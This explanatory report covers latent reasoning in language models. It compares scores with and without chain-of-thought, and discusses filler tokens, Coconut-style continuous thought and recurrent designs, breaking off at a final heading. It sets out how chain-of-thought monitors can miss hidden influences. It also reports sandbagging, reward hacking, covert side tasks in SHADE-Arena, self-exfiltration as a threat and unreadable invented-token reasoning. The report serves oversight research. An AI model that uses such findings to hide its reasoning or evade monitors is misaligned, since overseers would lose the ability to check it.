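# Latent and recurrent reasoning in language models, and the gap between unaided and reasoning-augmented capability

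## Written reasoning as a multiplier on what a model can do

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model does in its internal activations instead of in text. Popular writers call it "neuralese". Models more commonly use a chain of thought (CoT), which is intermediate reasoning they write out before an answer or action. They do far better on hard problems when they can write first, and people can read what they write. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits CoT with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the past two years. Some newer designs move part of the reasoning from text back into the activations. How much that matters depends on what a model can do between one word and the next, so this report explains the architecture first.

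### What happens in one forward pass

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture formally.

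The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information for each position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received. The vector a layer outputs at each position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

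Designers choose a model's number of layers before training, and it is the same for a question about the capital of France as for a competition geometry problem. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work on, but the model processes them in parallel, so the number of steps that can follow one another doesn't increase. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the model can finish the calculation in one pass only if the whole chain fits within its layers.

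The next pass can only partly pick up where the last one stopped. Its attention steps can use hidden states from earlier positions, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. In a model with 40 layers, the hidden state from layer 20 can feed layer 21 at later positions, but never layer 5. The hidden state from layer 40 has no layer above it, so only the output step uses it, to produce a token. That token becomes the next input and goes through all 40 layers.

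So in an ordinary transformer the written token is the only route by which a result from a late layer gets back to an early one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among others, rest much of their case on this information-flow argument. In the terms that Li and colleagues use, writing a token back resets the "depth" of an intermediate result to zero. (Continuous-thought and recurrent-depth models break the argument, since they give hidden states another way back to the early layers.)

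Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch on a task where the input is a list of shuffles of five objects and the answer depends on applying them all in order. Models that had to answer at once mostly got about 20% right, which is what guessing among five numbers would give. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle solved the task. To check whether the extra information in the training data explained the difference, the experimenters also trained models to predict every intermediate arrangement without receiving those predictions as input. This did not close the gap, so the benefit came from having the earlier result available as input for the next step.

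Their theorems generalize this result. Without a CoT, a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose arithmetic rounds to a fixed number of digits, can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are roughly those that circuits of constant depth can handle however long the input grows. With *T* written steps, the same kind of transformer can reproduce any Boolean circuit of *T* gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the values it needs and computes the next gate. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer is still limited to AC⁰, because a constant-depth circuit can try every possible scratchpad in parallel and keep the consistent one.

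These results describe what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow without limit. They do not establish what training will find, and the separation for the shuffling task depends on a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. They also do not show how much serial work a large commercial model can fit into its layers on problems of realistic size, which has to be measured. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites one older measurement consistent with these results. On synthetic problems that chain simple text operations together, the pass rate of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. This evidence is indirect at best, because Codex was writing programs many tokens long and could in principle have used those tokens as working space.

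### From a prompting trick to a trained skill

Researchers had models write intermediate steps before anyone called it a chain of thought. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, in which models wrote out intermediate computations, mostly for programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a sufficiently large model needs no special training to do this. The prompt contained eight worked examples, each with its reasoning spelled out, and the model imitated the format on new questions.

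They also tested why the written reasoning helps, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical word problems. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% with a CoT. When the prompt had it first write a row of dots equal in length to the equation the problem required, it solved 6.4%, so the extra forward passes alone did not help. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1%, which is evidence against the idea that the worked examples only help the model recall relevant facts. Li and colleagues say their theory predicts the dots result, because a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

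Wei and colleagues wanted the technique to improve scores, and called interpretability "just a side effect". They noted that the technique offered "an interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

Developers then began training models to reason in writing. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model whose CoT OpenAI had shaped with reinforcement learning. This method makes a model's outputs more or less likely according to a reward. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning on each question. OpenAI published few details of its method, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published much more about its own.

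For a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a loop with few parts. The system samples 16 responses to each question. Fixed rules check whether the final answer is right, for example by comparing a number or running code against test cases, and whether the reasoning sits between the required tags. Each response then gets a score relative to its group,

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

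and the update makes responses with a positive *A* more likely. No part of the reward looked at the content of the reasoning. The model's responses nevertheless grew longer over training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more checking and backtracking in them. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, went from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This kind of training has an advantage over prompting for anyone who wants to read the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary model is prompted to reason, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. When training rewards outcomes alone, the reasoning only has to lead to a right answer, so it can contain things that would lose reward in the model's visible outputs, such as an intention to cheat.

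Such a reward also does nothing to keep the text readable. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one CoT. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. It also scored the reasoning together with the answer for harmlessness, which reintroduces some of the pressure to look good. By contrast, when OpenAI launched o1, it argued that monitoring the CoT only works if developers do not train policy compliance or user preferences onto it. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw text.

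### Two scores and the ratio between them

A model's unaided capability, also called its no-CoT capability, is its score when it must answer without writing any reasoning. Its reasoning-augmented capability is its score when it may write out its reasoning at length first. The reasoning multiplier is the second score divided by the first. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 20% of a test right without written reasoning and 70% right with it has a multiplier of 3.5.

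The 2022 experiments of Wei and colleagues supply real pairs of scores. The multipliers in the last column are simple divisions of their figures.

| Model and task | Direct answer | With CoT | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, multi-step word problems (GSM8K) | 17.9% | 56.9% | 3.2 |
| PaLM 540B, one-step word problems (SingleOp) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 |
| PaLM 8B, multi-step word problems (GSM8K) | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.8 |
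| LaMDA 137B, joining the last letters of two words | 5.8% | 77.5% | 13.4 |

The table includes two versions of PaLM, another Google model, with 540 billion and 8 billion parameters. The small version wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which made its results slightly worse. All these models are long obsolete, but the table shows that the multiplier depends on both the model and the task. Written reasoning doesn't help with one-step problems, as we would expect from the information-flow argument.

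The ratio can also be misleading. PaLM scored 94.1% unaided on one-step problems, so the multiplier could not exceed 1.06, however much written reasoning helped. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses raise the unaided score, which lowers the ratio. Some reported comparisons don't test the same model with and without written reasoning. OpenAI reported 74% for o1 on the 2024 AIME and 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o, but the two models were trained differently. R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training, and its prompt asked for reasoning throughout.

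Safety evaluators care about the two scores because of scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals by an AI system. A scheming precursor is an ability that such a system would need, such as planning several moves ahead or reasoning about how its overseers check its work. Suppose the invented scores of 20% and 70% came from a test of planning around a monitor. The 20% indicates how well the model could plan without writing down its reasoning. To reach 70%, it would have to write its reasoning out, and a person or another model could then read it.

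The multiplier is not enough by itself. A model that scores 2% unaided and 7% with written reasoning has the same multiplier, 3.5, as one that scores 20% and 70%, but it can plan almost nothing without writing its reasoning down, while the stronger model might be a real worry. For oversight, the unaided score seems to me more telling than the multiplier, and the gap between the two scores shows how much a monitor could catch.

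Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, calls opaque reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming. As a proxy for this ability, he uses performance on math problems answered without a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the relevant capabilities, and another Anthropic risk report includes "limited opaque reasoning and agentic capabilities" as a claim in its safety argument.

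### Having to think out loud, and tending to

Korbak and colleagues summarize the hopeful side of this as the externalized reasoning property. The property is that when a task is hard enough, a transformer must use its CoT as working memory for intermediate results, and people can by default understand what it writes there.

The claim about working memory follows from the architecture, given a hard enough task, while the claim about understanding is an observation about current models, which tend to use words the way people do because they learn from vast amounts of human text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could come to use tokens with different meanings that nobody can decode. The reasoning would then still pass through the text, but a monitor would learn nothing from reading it.

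They also distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its CoT. The model may be unable to do the task without writing its reasoning down (necessity), or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to (propensity). Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack" in their CoT, and it is unclear how much of this was due to necessity and how much to propensity.

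The difference matters because a model that writes out its reasoning only from habit may stop. It might notice that someone monitors its reasoning, or a training penalty on length might teach it to skip steps. In either case, it would still need to write on a task that exceeds what its layers can do in one pass. Where writing is optional, Korbak and colleagues think monitoring can still catch some misbehaviour, but a CoT that shows none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

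Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a model needs written reasoning to solve a hard task, the text may contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, have since shown a mild version of this. They gave four open models hard prediction tasks, including a medical diagnosis, and compared how often a model reached the target answer with and without an attribute of the patient in the prompt. If a model gave the right diagnosis in 50% of samples with the attribute and 40% without it (invented numbers again), at least a fifth of the correct answers in the first group would depend partly on the attribute. They counted a CoT as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without one, which rules out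 text that merely rationalises an answer the model had already reached.

On the diagnosis task, among correct responses for which the CoT was necessary, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The text almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units before it can make a diagnosis, but a single forward pass may then be enough to take the patient's age into account. The model therefore needs the CoT to reach its answer, even though the influence the monitor is looking for can act without it.

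They also found failures where the influence could not operate separately from the CoT, for instance because it subtly biased many of the written steps. They hypothesize that the CoT becomes monitorable once the hidden content itself needs a long enough run of consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it. A detailed plan for sabotage plausibly needs such a run and a bias about a patient's sex does not, so the result is less alarming for scheming than the percentages alone suggest. But the hypothesis is unproven, and the tasks were harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour.

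Some harms take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, require planning and evading detection, and therefore a lot of written reasoning. They call it an open question whether this holds for the most serious harms in general. Once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks, a single harmful action may take hardly any reasoning. And as models become able to do more complex reasoning in their hidden states, fewer tasks will require written reasoning. This change should first appear as a rising unaided score.

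## Measuring models with and without written reasoning

To measure how well a model reasons without writing, an evaluator has to stop it from writing out its reasoning. Many commercial models have a setting that turns extended reasoning off. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the evaluator can also write the start of the reply and let the model continue. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They inserted an empty reasoning block, so the model had to continue as if it had finished reasoning. Their prompts ended with "Answer:" to make the answer the natural continuation.

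The model can still reason inside its answer. If the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the model might write "74 + 6 = 80", which is a short CoT. A strict evaluator therefore caps the output at a few tokens and rejects any reply that contains working. Questions with short answers suit the test best, because every token of a long answer gives the model another pass. For the reasoning-augmented score, the evaluator runs the same questions with reasoning on and a generous length limit. (All this only removes reasoning in text, so a recurrent-depth model could still take its extra steps.)

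A model's unaided score depends partly on how the evaluator sets up the test. Brauer and colleagues put five examples in each prompt, which show the model what an immediate answer looks like. Fine-tuning on similar tasks goes further by training the model to answer immediately. An evaluator can also repeat the question several times, or put meaningless "filler" tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

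### Minutes of maths without a chain of thought

Maths problems suit this measurement because their answers are short even when the working is long. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a set of maths problems that Greenblatt had built and expressed the results as a 50%-reliability time horizon, which is the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had unaided horizons of about 2.4 minutes when the prompt contained each problem once, and about 3.3 minutes with five repeats. The human times are Greenblatt's estimates of difficulty, so the exact number of minutes is less reliable than a comparison between models on the same problems.

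Anthropic's report also shows that the choice of problems can make a model seem far better at reasoning without a CoT than it is. Opus 4.6 scored high without a CoT on the 2025 AIME, even though most of those problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes the result to benchmark leakage, meaning that the exam was in the model's training data.

Opus 4.6 did no better than its predecessor on the uncontaminated problems, but two closely related models are too few to establish a trend. Greenblatt tested a longer series of models and estimated in late 2025 that the unaided horizon was doubling about every nine months.

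It is harder to say how this compares with growth in overall ability. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the maths horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is "much higher" with a CoT than without one, but published neither figure. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to make the comparison. Companies would compute the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, once for unaided performance and once for overall performance, then check each new architecture or training method against the historical relationship between the two. To use invented numbers, if one point of unaided ECI has usually come with one point of overall ECI, a new design that adds five unaided points and only one overall would deserve a close look. The proposal contains no measurements,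 so for now the best public evidence on growth comes from one kind of task, with no matching series for models with reasoning switched on.

### Following a chain of facts

Fact-recall tests separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to combine it, which can be hard to do with a maths problem. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", with reasoning off. This takes two "hops", from the film to the director and from the director to the year. They tested a model on a chain of facts only if it could answer every single-hop question in the chain. They also removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct link between two entities that should be several hops apart.

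DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions from memory. With four or more hops, none got more than 12%, even though each model knew every fact involved. They did much better when the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed in with 16 decoy chains. All of them then answered at least 94% of questions correctly with up to three hops, and Kimi got 81% with four and 29% with six.

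The order of the layers probably explains much of this difference. Brauer and colleagues describe earlier work by Biran and colleagues, who found that models identify the middle entity, such as the director, in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. If the first lookup finishes too late, the layers that could do the second have already run. Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66% of the previously wrong answers by copying a hidden state from a late layer back into an early one. Writing the middle entity as a token similarly makes it available to the early layers. Facts in the prompt cause less trouble because attention can fetch them at many layers.

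How a model learned a fact also seems to matter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, so the models could not have simply memorised the combined answer. They could not combine two made-up facts, but could succeed when one was real. A score on one kind of fact may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another.

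The amount of reasoning a hop requires also varies by task. In their other test, Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network of 50–60 nodes in the prompt and asked for a node exactly one, two or three hops from a starting point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a correct node 99–100% of the time at one hop, 9–40% at two and 12–24% at three. In networks of this size and density, roughly a quarter of all nodes lie three hops from a typical start, so the three-hop results are no better than guessing. The same models could follow a chain of three facts in the prompt almost perfectly. Unlike a chain of facts, which has only one path, a network branches at every step, and the model must also exclude nodes that it could reach by a shorter route.

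### Why a row of dots can help

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that filler dots made no difference to LaMDA's score. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler either, but cautions that this may not hold for larger models. Filler has since helped a larger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Brauer and colleagues cite Greenblatt's result that 300 counting tokens raised its accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

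Brauer and colleagues then looked for the effect in open models. The table gives accuracy without filler and with one of the better-performing fillers.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add a given number | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Recall a name and give a letter of it | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
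| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Filler tokens, such as dots, give a model more space to work in parallel. The model can use each extra position to look something up or hold a partial result, and the position that produces the answer can read from all of them. But a dot carries no result back to the first layer, so filler tokens don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, which limits the length of its chain before it answers, however many dots the prompt contains.

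The hidden states fit this account. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, Brauer and colleagues detected the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum only in the last layers just before the answer. To test whether the model used this content, they paired questions that had the same given number but different facts, then replaced the stored states at one question's dots with those from the other. With 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. Filler before the question did not help in their tests, as we would expect, since the states at those positions can't contain information about a question that comes later.

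The system of equations shows the largest gains from filler even though each value depends on the one before, probably because the model carries out the same short chain more reliably. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with and without the dots, but were spread over more positions with them. Their comparison is visual and covers a single task, so it is weaker evidence than the architectural argument. Anthropic relies on the same argument for Mythos Preview, which it believes gets a limited benefit from filler, and concludes that the extra reasoning must be "almost strictly parallel".

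Repeating the problem also adds positions, and it may help in another way. An ordinary transformer processes the opening words of a question without access to the rest. In the second copy, it can process those words using the whole problem. This could account for some of the improvement from 2.4 to 3.3 minutes in the Claude models, although Anthropic's figures do not separate this effect from that of the added positions.

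Some gains from filler have causes other than extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication with the open model Qwen3-235B. The kinds that did the most harm when the prompt had no examples gave the best results when it had five or ten. The number of extra positions can't explain that reversal, so the paper concludes that some fillers work by shifting the model into a different mode of behaviour. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, mostly in smaller models, but the best filler character varied. For one small model, it was a full stop on a general-knowledge test and a line break on a science test. The failure of one filler is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use any filler.

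The model can also write the filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. In the counting case, a monitor that reads only the text would see the model count to 25 but would not see any working for the equation.

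### How far to trust a low score

An unaided score measures a model's performance under one protocol, and a better protocol might produce a higher score. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report "well-elicited" scores, meaning scores measured after significant fine-tuning on similar tasks. Anthropic did no such fine-tuning for most of its tests of covert ability in Mythos Preview, so those figures are best treated as a lower bound on what the model could do after fine-tuning.

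A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for Opus 4.6 on maths, because it trained the model to do well on such problems, but finds it harder to rule out on tests of sabotage. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which rewards the model for showing what it can do. This works less well for testing whether a model can keep a secret from a monitor because, as Anthropic points out, training directly against the monitor would make the model unrealistically good at beating it.

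Scores near the ends of the scale are not very informative. Qwen3-235B got almost nothing right on a multi-step arithmetic task, with or without filler. On multiplication it already scored 90.6% with ten examples, and the best filler added 1.5 points. Neither result is much evidence of how useful filler is to the model on problems of moderate difficulty. The reasoning multiplier is especially unstable near zero. If a model scores 50% with written reasoning, one lucky answer in a hundred-question test could move its unaided score from 1% to 2% and cut the multiplier from 50 to 25. Time horizons avoid some of this by using problems of many difficulties, but they depend on estimates of how long the problems take humans.

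The most serious limitation of these puzzles is that they differ from scheming. A maths problem has one right answer and includes all the information the model needs, whereas a model planning sabotage would have to work out who is watching, choose among many actions and adjust when something goes wrong. Korbak and colleagues asked for tests of silent reasoning on "agentic" tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps, as well as on reasoning problems. Anthropic says it has no broad assessment of which sabotage-related tasks its models can do without extended thinking.

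The closest test in its reports is SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a hidden side task alongside its ordinary work without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The test doesn't distinguish the ability to reason silently from the ability to leave something unmentioned. It may also understate the risk, because the secret instruction is in the prompt and the model may be more likely to reveal it than a hidden goal of its own.

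Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is probably too weak at silent reasoning to "frequently and consistently" work out a complex sabotage plan from scratch without detection. The maths results support this conclusion fairly well for plans that need a long chain of steps. They are much less reassuring about subtle sandbagging, which Anthropic says may not take much sequential reasoning.

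## Continuous thought: feeding hidden states back into the model

Even with filler tokens, a result from a late layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token. In continuous thought, the model instead uses the hidden state from its last layer as the next input, either in place of a word or together with one. Biran and colleagues did something similar manually in their two-hop experiments. Continuous-thought models do it at every step, and their developers train them to use the fed-back state.

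### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the best-known design of this kind, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They object that most words in written reasoning only keep the text fluent while a few require difficult planning, yet a transformer spends almost the same computation on each.

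Normally the next input is the embedding of the token the model has just written, which is the vector that represents that token. Coconut writes no token while it is in "latent mode". A special marker opens latent mode, and from then on the last hidden state at each position becomes the input at the next. This works because hidden states and embeddings have the same length. If the opening marker is at position *i* and the closing marker at position *j*, the model receives

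*e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*x*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁, …, *h*ⱼ₋₁, *e*(*x*ⱼ), …

where *e*(*x*) is the embedding of token *x* and each *h* is a last hidden state, or one continuous thought. After the closing marker the model goes back to writing words. Hao and colleagues put the opening marker straight after the question. To decide when to close latent mode, they tried a small classifier and a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they mostly used the fixed number.

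An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn how to use them. Hao and colleagues start by fine-tuning the model on questions with written solutions. At stage *k* of the training, they replace the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* continuous thoughts, where *c* is the number of thoughts per step. For a three-step solution with *c* = 2, the model gets two thoughts at stage 1 and then writes steps two and three. At stage 2 it gets four thoughts and writes only step three, and at stage 3 it gets six thoughts and writes only the answer.

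Training scores the model only on the words that remain, so a thought doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next. This leaves the model free to find a better representation than language, but people may not be able to translate a thought back into the missing step.

### What the thoughts contribute

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on three sets of problems. GSM8K contains the mathematical word problems that Wei and colleagues used. In ProntoQA, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given rules. In ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues created, the model reads statements such as "Every dax is a wug" and decides which of two categories something belongs to. The statements form a network with many dead ends, so the model has to find the path that leads to the correct category.

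| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only, no CoT | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same curriculum, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, double the score of the model trained only on answers but well below written CoT. Coconut wrote no reasoning, so this is formally an unaided score, even though the model took six extra sequential steps. On ProsQA, it beat written CoT by almost 20 points while generating 14 tokens per problem instead of 49.

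The last two rows of the table make the ProsQA result much less impressive. A pause token is a filler token with a learned embedding, and it carries no hidden state back to the first layer. With the same curriculum, pause tokens did as well as continuous thoughts on both logic tasks, and even deleting the steps without replacing them scored only 1.5 points lower on ProsQA. So most of the improvement on ProsQA came from gradually removing the written steps. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck in these tasks. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by ten points, which is better evidence that the feedback itself helps.

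The model also needed the curriculum. When Hao and colleagues trained it directly on the last stage, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the model trained only on answers.

### Can one thought hold several branches?

A written step usually commits the model to one path, but a vector can in principle represent several at once. Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut uses this to do something like a breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. To examine this, they ended latent mode early, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each concept it could name next.

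In the main example, the problem starts from "Alex", who belongs to four made-up categories. After one thought, the most probable next concept was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through a different category, "grimpus". A search that kept only "lempus" after the first thought would have missed "rorpus". Over the whole test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second, which fits a search that narrows as it goes.

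A model that is unsure of the answer and isn't searching could produce the same probabilities. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that the probabilities look like a tree search but do not show that Coconut needs one to solve ProsQA. In the paper's analysis, Coconut settles on its final answer early.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether Coconut's latent thoughts are needed. They trained GPT-2 and three somewhat newer small models with Coconut's curriculum, then removed the thoughts at test time. GPT-2 reproduced the high ProsQA score, getting 99.0% both with and without the thoughts, and none of the four models dropped by more than one percentage point. When the researchers projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary, the final answer dominated from the first thought onward. In a model with written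 CoT, the correct next step dominated early on and the final answer took over only at the last step. They conclude that the fine-tuned Coconut model works out the answer in a single forward pass and then copies it along.

Models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified version of ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its thoughts encoded the correct next step alongside the alternatives. So training can produce continuous thoughts that hold several branches. But GPT-2 already had biases from ordinary pretraining, and it learned an easier solution that made the search unnecessary.

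Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 75.2% to 37.3% when given another question's written CoT. With Coconut, it fell only from 71.3% to 69.9% when the latent thoughts were swapped. The other three models showed the same contrast. However, Zhang and colleagues had taught these models to use latent thoughts on ProntoQA, so the thoughts may have had little to contribute to general-knowledge questions. This makes the result weaker than the ProsQA one.

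*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), by contrast, reports evidence of parallel reasoning. It uses a different training method, Latent-SFT, and tests models on GSM8K-style problems that each have several alternative solutions. It measures how many of those solutions leave traces in the latent states, and its models consistently pass the paper's threshold for parallel reasoning. But a trace doesn't establish that the model uses it to reach the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) addresses this problem with two controls. One keeps Coconut's curriculum but replaces the feedback with pause tokens, because a pattern that also appears without feedback can't be evidence that feedback produces it. The other keeps the feedback but changes the order in which the curriculum's stages are sampled during training.

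On present evidence, the explanation that the original Coconut model works by search looks wrong, or at least unnecessary. The model's lead over pause tokens on GSM8K still stands, because these replications removed or swapped thoughts on other tasks.

### Blends of words and invented tokens

*Soft Thinking* (2025) describes a milder change that needs no training. At each step the model computes its usual probabilities, but the next input is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

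*ẽ* = Σₖ *p*ₖ *e*ₖ

If the model assigns a probability of 70% to "add" and 30% to "subtract", the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.3 times that of "subtract". The paper reports higher accuracy and shorter outputs on mathematics and programming tests, and attributes both results to exploring several paths in parallel.

Here too, later work found little parallel exploration. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) concludes that models mostly follow the most probable token in the blend, and that adding randomness to the blend's weights improves results on eight benchmarks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced individual blends with their most probable token in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and compared the hidden states that followed. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The blends were already close to single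 tokens, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 96–4 split between two tokens. A monitor that printed only the most probable token at each step would therefore miss little, at least until someone trains a model to use the others.

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji and colleagues (2026) have models reason in invented tokens that have no human meaning, so nobody can read the reasoning. The information-flow argument still holds, because each token is one choice from a finite list. The method deliberately gives models the kind of private vocabulary that Korbak and colleagues worried they might drift into by accident.

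### Why feedback is expensive to train

Ordinary transformers train quickly because they can process thousands of positions at once and predict the next token at each. This is possible because the training text already exists and no position needs the last-layer hidden state of the one before. Feeding hidden states back into the model removes this advantage, because the input at position 500 then includes the last-layer hidden state from position 499, which depends on the one from position 498, and so on back to the start.

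Coconut therefore needs *n* + 1 sequential forward passes to train on an example with *n* thoughts. This was manageable for GPT-2 with six thoughts. Exact feedback at every token of an 8,192-token training text would replace one parallel pass with 8,192 sequential steps. The earlier Feedback Transformer (2020) let every layer attend to a summary of all the layers at earlier positions, so it also had to train sequentially.

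Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, describes this as an apparently fundamental trade-off between training that runs in parallel and forward passes that can do more. He writes that parallel training has mattered more so far. In the comments on his post, nostalgebraist adds that a developer who can afford to train a Coconut version of a transformer could train a larger transformer instead. Latent feedback is worth using only if it beats that larger model at the same cost, and the papers Arike reviewed did little to test this.

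### The Full-bandwidth Transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, get around much of the cost with a design in which the model still writes a token at every step. The hidden state accompanies the token instead of replacing it. If *e*ₜ is the embedding of the token the model has just written and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the last hidden state that produced it, the next input is

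*u*ₜ = *W*ᴴ*h*ₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ*e*ₜ)

*W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each component gets through. Wang and colleagues chose this form because a model that added the two vectors might learn to ignore the hidden state, although they saw no sign of that in a small test.

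The name refers to how much information returns to the first layer. The model has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so a written token can carry at most about 17 bits. The hidden state is a list of 1,536 numbers. The model has already computed these numbers and would otherwise use them only to choose the token. Feeding them back adds two matrix multiplications per token, which slowed generation by 2.3% on a single graphics processor.

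#### Training in several passes

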